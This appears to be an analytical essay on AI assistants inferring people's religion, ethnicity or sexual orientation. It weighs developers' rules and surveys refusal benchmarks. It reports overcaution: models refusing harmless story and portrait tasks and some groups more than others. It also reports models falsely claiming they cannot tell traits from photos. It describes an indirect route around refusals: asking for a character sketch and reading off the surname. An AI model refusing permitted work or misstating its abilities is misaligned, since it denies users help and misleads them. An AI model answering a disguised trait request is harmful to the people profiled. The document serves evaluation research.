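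An assistant usually has more than two choices. Suppose 1,000 people each upload a membership list and ask the assistant to rank the names by how likely each person is to be Muslim. Of these users, 990 have a legitimate purpose, and each would get one unit of benefit from the ranking. The other ten are looking for targets, and each would use the ranking to do 200 units of harm. Suppose also that estimating only how many people on the list are Muslim would give the legitimate users 80% of the benefit and limit the harm from each misuse to 10 units.

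| Response | Benefit | Harm | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked names | 990 | 2,000 | −1,010 |
| Estimated total only | 792 | 100 | 692 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody knows the real numbers, and Anthropic does not supply any. But the example shows why a model should look for a response between a full answer and a refusal. It also shows a weakness of adding up benefits and harms, because the users benefit while the people on the lists are harmed.

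The setting can change how the model should weigh a request. The same upload is more worrying in a tool for border guards than in one for pollsters. A user's explanation can also matter, even though the model can't check it. Anthropic holds that someone who lies to get help takes on part of the responsibility for what follows, which is fair to the developer but doesn't protect the person on the list. Thinking about everyone who might send a message also helps when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces, because the model can consider what usually results from helping with such a series.

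OpenAI's October 2025 Spec relies more on what the user reveals. If someone indicates an illegal purpose, the model should refuse, even if it would give the same information in another context. If the purpose is unclear, the model should usually assume good intent and comply, unless another rule forbids it. It should never ask about the user's intentions to decide whether to refuse. An assistant that followed this rule could ask the credit union's analyst what the race column was for to suggest a better method, but not as a test the analyst had to pass, since a dishonest user would pass it anyway.

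### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgment

A developer could set a fixed rule, such as "Never say what religion a private person probably has." Users would know what to expect, outsiders could easily check whether the model complied, and a persistent user would struggle to argue the model out of it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a related case for a clear public framework that people can understand and help shape.

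But the rule would also produce bad refusals. If a genealogist found her great-grandmother's ketubah, a Jewish marriage contract, the assistant would refuse to say that her great-grandmother was probably Jewish. The developer could keep adding exceptions, such as for dead relatives, historians and users asking about themselves, but each one would give dishonest users another way to get around the rule by lying.

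Judgment works better in cases nobody foresaw, but it is harder to predict and check. Two people might get different responses because one writes more politely. A model judging whether a user is dangerous might also rely on the user's apparent ethnicity. For example, it might be more suspicious of a question about Uyghurs if the question is in Chinese, and so treat a Chinese graduate student like a police officer because of the ethnicity it inferred from the language.

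In its constitution, Anthropic generally prefers judgment to firm rules. It worries that training a model to follow a narrow rule even where the rule makes no sense could affect the model's behaviour more widely. For example, a model that always recommends professional help, even to people who don't need it, might learn to put protecting itself ahead of helping people. Anthropic keeps firm rules for cases where mistakes would be very serious, where the model's judgment may not be reliable enough, or where people would otherwise have a reason to try to manipulate the model.

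Mowshowitz sees a widening contrast between Anthropic, which emphasises character, and OpenAI, which still emphasises rules of action. In practice, the companies overlap considerably. OpenAI now wants models to use judgment where their instructions don't cover a case, though it also warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants would undermine that person's agency. Anthropic's usage policy flatly bans biometric categorisation.

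Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The older privacy examples have the same problem, since hardly anyone thinks an assistant should hand out strangers' credit card numbers. An example about a researcher who wants every voter in a county labelled by religion would be more instructive, because the purpose is good but the resulting file would be dangerous.

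Firm rules and case-by-case judgment suit different requests. A police force that wants named people ranked by religion has good reason to disguise its purpose, and the harm a mistake does to the people it detains can't be undone, so a firm rule makes sense. Describing a woman's headscarf to her blind colleague carries little risk, and the best description depends on small differences of context that a rule would handle badly.

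### The argument that refusal is futile

Some people doubt that any of these rules matter, because a user who is refused can download a model that will comply. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz asks whether capable open models make the whole Model Spec irrelevant.

In Dasanaike's tests on American voters' names, open-weight models came close to the commercial ones. Meta's Llama 4 policy forbids some of these inferences, but Meta can't see what people do with a model on their own computers. Users can also retrain such a model until it stops refusing.

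The argument also assumes that people will make the effort. A ministry with its own engineers will, but a manager who is idly curious about Daniel Roth, or someone looking for an insult during an online argument, may not. Much of the harm from trait inference comes from casual requests like these, and a small obstacle can prevent some of it.

In the example of the 1,000 membership lists, suppose eight of the ten people looking for targets could easily get an equally good ranking elsewhere. Refusing would stop only the other two, so giving everyone the ranked names would add 400 units of harm instead of 2,000. The balance would be 990 − 400 = 590, which is better than refusing, but giving only the estimated total would be better still, at 792 − 20 = 772. Open-weight models can therefore weaken the case for refusing outright without making the ranked list the best response.

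Broad refusals seem harder to justify when the people least able to switch to another model often have good reasons to ask. A police contractor can set up an open-weight model more easily than a blind passenger at a bus stop can, so the passenger loses more if an assistant refuses to describe anyone's appearance.

The substitutes are also sometimes worse, as Dasanaike found with small models in Lebanon. Even where the models are equally capable, a licence will not deter a secret police force, but it can deter a company that sells its products openly, because its customers' lawyers may read the terms.

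In its rules, OpenAI accepts part of the argument that refusing is futile when other tools can do the same task. This is one of its reasons for letting models translate or reformat sensitive text. It does not apply this reasoning to users who reveal an illegal purpose, because helping them would amount to endorsing their plans, whether or not another tool is available. The argument also undermines itself if every developer adopts it. Each would then comply because the others do, and a user with a list of names could ask an assistant instead of having to download a tool.

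## Testing whether models refuse, hedge or answer as intended

Developers' own scores are a limited guide to how their models behave, because each developer chooses which requests to test and what counts as a correct refusal. Outside researchers have tested models from several companies with similar requests. Most of these researchers asked for a trait outright and counted refusals, but some tried indirect requests and got very different results from the same models.

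### Asking for ethnicity outright

*MMDT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of safety tests for models that handle images. One test asked models to predict age and ethnicity from 435 selfies and identity photos of 29 people. Every model predicted ethnicity more accurately than age. GPT-4V was the most accurate and refused least, while GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama 3.2 often refused.

This result is odd for GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it not to state people's age or race. The wording of the requests or a later change to the model might explain it.

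Xu and colleagues also gave the models harmless tasks involving pictures of people, such as writing a short story about a doctor and a nurse. Llama 3.2 refused 85% of the story requests, in one case on the grounds that it couldn't create sexually explicit content. It also refused 99% of requests to choose the more historically accurate of two portraits. GPT-4o didn't refuse any requests of either kind. In a test with only requests to infer ethnicity, GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 would look similarly careful, but only GPT-4o seems to tell those requests apart from harmless ones.

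Llama 3.2 also got the best average score for treating groups equally in these stories. It earned the score largely by not writing them.

GPT-4o was much less cautious about identifying places. Given street views that contained some text, it named the right country 98% of the time and the right city 60% of the time. Hardly any model ever refused. Yet an address can be strong evidence of someone's race, as BISG shows.

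### Asking for the same thing another way

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) compares how image models from Google and OpenAI respond to questions about AI-generated faces and to requests to alter them. Both models consistently refused to say whether a person shown alone was gay or straight, typically replying that appearance can't settle the question. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, Google's Gemini refused 92% of the time and OpenAI's model 91%.

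The researchers then asked the models to edit 1,002 faces to make each person look, for example, Hispanic and gay, or White and straight. Gemini almost never refused. OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of these requests, depending on the collection the faces came from. It refused more often if the request included "gay" rather than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black and White ones. It also sometimes refused a request and then carried out the same request on another try.

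The altered pictures differed in consistent ways. A simple program could distinguish the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its accuracy reached 99.8% for "Hispanic" and "White" pictures.

A model that alters faces but won't answer questions about them may still be consistent about privacy, because altering a picture reveals nothing about the person in it. But its refusals hide how readily it draws on stereotypes. A request to make a man "look Muslim" would probably have a similar result, since a face alone shows religion no better than it shows sexual orientation. Datta and colleagues did not test religion or ask the models directly to infer anyone's ethnicity.

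The researchers came close to testing ethnicity in another experiment. They asked models to imagine the person in an altered picture as a character in a novel, without mentioning the alteration. The most common surnames included Chen and Tanaka for the "Asian" pictures, and Torres and Ramirez for the "Hispanic" ones. A user who wanted a model's guess about a stranger's ethnicity could therefore ask for a character sketch and look at the surname.

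Researchers can use the same gap to study bias in models that refuse direct questions. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a photograph as information about the user and sets tasks unrelated to the person pictured, such as writing a story, explaining a term or answering an exam question. GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused none of a sample of these tasks, although earlier bias tests had drawn many refusals. The researchers compared answers across photographs and found that the jobs and university subjects in GPT-4o's stories varied with the gender of the person pictured.

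### Traits that models volunteer

A model asked to describe a picture may mention "a young Asian woman with brown eyes" when the user only wanted to know about a park bench in it. *PrivMark* (Xing, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) measured such unrequested details separately from answers to direct questions. It used 400 pictures of people, each with three requests for a description and one direct question about age, gender, race, eye colour or weight. Of the three open-weight models, LLaVA-1.5 refused 2.8% of the direct questions, Qwen2.5-VL 9.0% and InternVL3 53.7%.

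They also looked for patterns in the models' internal activity linked to leaving traits out of a description, and for those linked to refusing a question. The two kinds of pattern were almost unrelated. This suggests that training a model to refuse direct questions may do little to change which traits it mentions without being asked.

PrivMark is meant for people who publish photographs. It makes small changes to the pixels so that a model is more likely to leave traits out or refuse to state them. When the researchers aimed the changes at descriptions, the three models mentioned the five traits 60% to 86% less often. The models' accuracy on unrelated questions about pictures also fell, from just over 60% to between 45% and 50%.

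The changes to the pictures had less effect on commercial models, whose internals the researchers could not use. Mentions fell by 20% to 26% for GPT-4o, about 6% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 24% to 35% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Random noise of the same strength reduced them by 13% for GPT-4o and 21% for Claude, so part of the reduction came from lowering the picture quality.

Xing and colleagues counted words from a fixed list, which could miss a description that implies someone's race without naming it. They also treated every use of a listed word as a leak. But most of the blind people Bennett and colleagues interviewed wanted to know more about people's appearance, so a model that never mentioned skin tone would be less useful to them.

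### Visible roles and hidden traits

Some vision systems point at things in a picture instead of describing them. If the user types "the red car", the system produces a heat map showing where the car is. In *When Pointing Becomes Profiling*, Azizi, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, SteerViT, with 72 prompts on pictures of people doing recognisable jobs. Some prompts described something visible, such as "the police officer". Others named an absent object, such as "the pizza", or a trait the picture could not show, such as "the Muslim" or "the person with HIV".

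SteerViT can't refuse, because its heat map must always add up to 100%. The researchers instead checked whether it produced a flatter map for prompts it should have refused. They compared each of these prompts with one it should have answered, using the same measure as Kosinski's pairwise accuracy. SteerViT scored 52%, which is about chance.

Stereotypes influenced which person the model chose. In pictures of four people of different races, it chose the Black person 9.2 percentage points more often when given words such as "thief" than when given job titles.

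Qwen2.5-VL can reply that nobody in the picture fits. It refused 82% of the prompts about hidden traits, but that is less reassuring because it also refused 51% of the prompts about visible jobs.

Azizi and colleagues added a "none of these" option to SteerViT and trained the system to use it. The pairwise score rose to 99.7%, and the system never refused a visible job. It refused 99.8% of the sensitive words it had seen in training but only 62% of new ones. The pairwise score on new words was still 99.8%, because it measures only whether prompts are in the right order. Many of the new sensitive words ranked above the harmless ones but didn't reach the cut-off for refusal. On real photographs, the system never refused new words about nationality or migration.

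Training the system only to refuse barely changed its racial bias. The researchers had to train it separately to spread its attention evenly when a prompt gave no visual reason to prefer anyone.

They also had to decide which traits are visible. They let the system point at "the Black person" but not at "the Muslim". That rule works for their pictures, but it would be too strict for a photograph where one woman wears a hijab.

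*CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested for a related error, judging people's character or behaviour from their looks. Its 378 questions are about matters such as who seems trustworthy or suitable for a job, and the pictures give nothing to go on except clothing, race, expression and similar cues. The right response is to decline. InternVL3-14B, the best of the 16 models, declined 51.3% of the time, compared with 37.8% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.5% for Ovis2.5, the joint worst.

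Another part of the benchmark measures over-refusal with 296 harmless requests that contain alarming words or images. Models that declined more of the unfair questions often declined more of the harmless requests too. Qwen3-VL-8B declined 38.6% of the unfair questions and answered 63.1% of the harmless requests. The version that reasons before answering declined 12.7% and answered 86.9%.

The trade-off doesn't always hold, however. InternVL3-14B answered 83.4% of the harmless requests, almost the same as LLaVA-1.5's 84.1%, but declined ten times as many of the unfair questions.

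Liu and colleagues also rewrote each picture and question as a single sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash did 29 points better on the unfair questions in this form, while InternVL3-8B did 12 points worse. A developer that tested only text could therefore badly overestimate or underestimate how well its model handles photographs.

### Refusing some groups more than others

An average refusal rate can hide large differences between groups. In *VISTA*, Liao, Deng and Ren (2026) asked six models the same questions about AI-generated pictures of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic and Middle Eastern people. Four models refused at most 2.2% of the questions for any group. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of questions about Asian people and 35.4% about Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% about Asian people and 49.1% about Middle Eastern people. Each group had only ten pictures, so peculiarities of the pictures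 might explain some of the gaps, but the gaps persisted when Liao and colleagues used real photographs instead.

The setting of a picture can also affect whether a model refuses. In *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), InternVL3-8B much more often refused to guess people's political values when the picture showed a Christian church or a Shinto shrine than when it showed a mosque or a Hindu temple. People pictured at a mosque were therefore less protected from guesses about their politics.

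With text, the difference can be reversed. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models refused harmful requests most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. That may be sensible if Jews and Muslims face more abuse. But a model that refuses more often when a prompt contains the word "Muslim" may also refuse a Muslim user who asks about her own family's surname.

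### "I can't tell" and "probably"

The refusal "I won't guess his ethnicity" is honest, but "Nobody can tell anything about ethnicity from a photo" is false, as the models' accuracy in MMDT shows. A user who believes the false claim may think her own pictures reveal nothing. The same claim about religion would be true of many photos and false of others.

A tester can catch false claims of inability by presenting the same evidence in a form the model will answer and checking how often it is right. The refusal rate is not a reliable substitute for this test, because in *MultiPriv* (2025), a privacy benchmark for vision-language models, some models refused so often that their scores understated what they could perceive. Refusals also varied with the language of the request and the type of information, so a model that seems incapable when asked in Chinese may be capable when asked in English.

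Hedged answers need a separate test. If a model labels 200 answers "about 80% likely" and 120 of them are right, its accuracy is 60% and its stated confidence is too high. The tester should also check each group separately, because a model could be right 80% of the time overall but 95% of the time for one Lebanese sect and 50% for another.

Accurate percentages aren't enough either. In a town where 70% of people are Christian, a model could answer "70% likely to be Christian" about everyone. It would be perfectly calibrated and useless. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts, detects this. It is the average of

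(p − y)²,

where p is the probability the model states, and y is 1 if the person has the trait and 0 if not. Lower is better. The model that always says 70% scores 0.21. Suppose that another model says 95% for half the town and 45% for the other half, and that both figures are accurate. It scores about 0.15, because it has used some evidence about each person.

### Checking models against written rules

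A tester also has to decide what the right response is, and one way is to use the developer's own rules. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) took statements from rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and used GPT-4.1 to write 20 test prompts for each statement. Three of the 16 models tested, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also judged whether the responses followed the statement, so they graded their own responses as well as those of other models.

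Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's 74% of the time (the paper's introduction gives 79%), and Gemini 2.0 Flash followed Google's 64% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair to Google because its rules came from a 2022 paper about an earlier chatbot, Sparrow. Newer models did not always do better; Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules more closely than its successor did.

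The judges disagreed somewhat. Gemini graded leniently and GPT-4.1 harshly, and both slightly favored their own responses when the prompts were based on their own companies' rules.

A high score means only that a model follows the rule as written. OpenAI's rules at the time asked for refusals of about one sentence, with a brief apology and no preaching. GPT models scored well, while Claude models scored badly because their refusals were long and contained commentary. Some of that commentary may have been judgmental, which the rule was meant to prevent. But a helpful explanation could also count as a failure, as it could in OpenAI's test of GPT-4V's refusal style.

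The method is also hard to apply to requests that the rules don't directly cover. For example, OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec doesn't directly cover guesses about a private person's religion.

### Matched requests

Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests that involve photographs and 20% of those that involve names. The photographs may have caused the difference, but the photo requests may also have been more sinister or have concerned more people. To find out, a tester can write matched requests, which are identical except for one factor.

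The table starts from the earlier example, in which a user planning a team dinner asks whether a colleague, Daniel Roth, is Jewish.

| Factor | Change to the request | How the response should change |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Add a public profile in which Roth describes his synagogue | Report what he says there |
| Trait | Ask whether he is Catholic | It shouldn't |
| Purpose | Say that the answer will affect a promotion | Decline and mention discrimination law |
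| Number of people | Ask for a label for each of 400 employees | Suggest an anonymous survey about food |
| Consent | Roth asks what his own name suggests | Explain the surname's history |

The tester should write down the expected responses before running the test and record what kind of response the model gives. Counting a refusal, a hedged answer and a group total all as "did not answer" loses most of the useful information.

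Matched pairs also make unequal treatment easier to detect. Suppose a tester writes 400 pairs of requests that differ only in whether a picture shows a church or a mosque. The model refuses only the church version in 60 pairs, refuses only the mosque version in 20, and treats both versions alike in the rest. The gap in refusal rates is (60 − 20) / 400, or 10 percentage points. If the building made no difference, the 80 mismatched pairs should split about 40 to 40, with a standard deviation of √80 / 2 ≈ 4.5. A split of 60 to 20 is more than four standard deviations from even, so chance is a very unlikely explanation.

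It is hard to make pairs that differ in only one attribute. Changing "Christopher" to "Mohammed" alters the apparent ethnicity as well as the religion, and swapping the face in a photograph risks changing other things too. Azizi and colleagues partly solved this by using AI-generated people who were identical except for one attribute, but this meant they weren't testing on real people.

The tester should send each request several times, since OpenAI's image model sometimes refused a request and sometimes complied with the same one. If a model refuses a request 80% of the time and each try is independent, a user who tries five times has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting an answer.

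Changing one factor at a time also misses failures that appear only when factors are combined. A model may handle photographs well and long lists well but fail on a folder of 400 photographs. With four kinds of input, three traits, four purposes, three group sizes, and consent either given or not, there are 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 288 combinations. Testing each combination five times in each of 20 wordings takes 28,800 responses. A computer can collect those quickly, but people would have to check a sample of the judgments.

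No test can make a model tell apart people who send the same message in the same setting, such as a stalker and a blind passenger who both upload a photo and ask "What does she look like?"

### Choosing between two models

Suppose users send an assistant 10,000 requests to infer traits, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. Model A refuses 98% of the harmful requests and 50% of the legitimate ones. Model B refuses 85% of the harmful requests and 4% of the legitimate ones.

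| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests it answers | 4 of 200 | 30 of 200 |
| Legitimate requests it refuses | 4,900 of 9,800 | 392 of 9,800 |
| Share of all requests it handles correctly | 51% | 96% |
| Share of its refusals that stop a harmful request | 4% | 30% |

Model A would score higher than B on a benchmark with only harmful requests, 98% to 85%, but B would have much higher overall accuracy. Neither result is enough to decide which model is better, because neither accounts for how bad each kind of mistake is.

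Let w be the harm from answering one harmful request, measured in wrongly refused legitimate requests. Model A's mistakes then cost 4w + 4,900 and model B's cost 30w + 392. The two are equal when

w = (4,900 − 392) / (30 − 4) ≈ 173.

A is better if answering a harmful request is more than 173 times as bad as refusing a legitimate one. Otherwise, B is better. Someone worried about a nosy colleague would probably set that ratio well below 173, while someone worried about a militia with a list of names would set it far higher.

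The threshold also depends on who uses the assistant. If only 0.1% of requests were harmful, as might be true of an app that describes pictures to blind people, w would have to exceed about 3,500 before A was better. If 20% were harmful, w would only have to exceed about 14. Testers can use a test set to measure a model's refusal rates, but not to learn how many real users mean harm.

A single value of w is too crude when requests differ so much. A request to label a list of people, for example, can cover thousands of names. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 requests are of this kind, and 50 of those 500 are harmful. If each model's refusal rates are the same for lists as for other requests, using A for the lists and B for everything else would refuse 6.5 more harmful list requests than using B throughout. It would also refuse 207 more legitimate ones, or about 32 for each additional harmful one.
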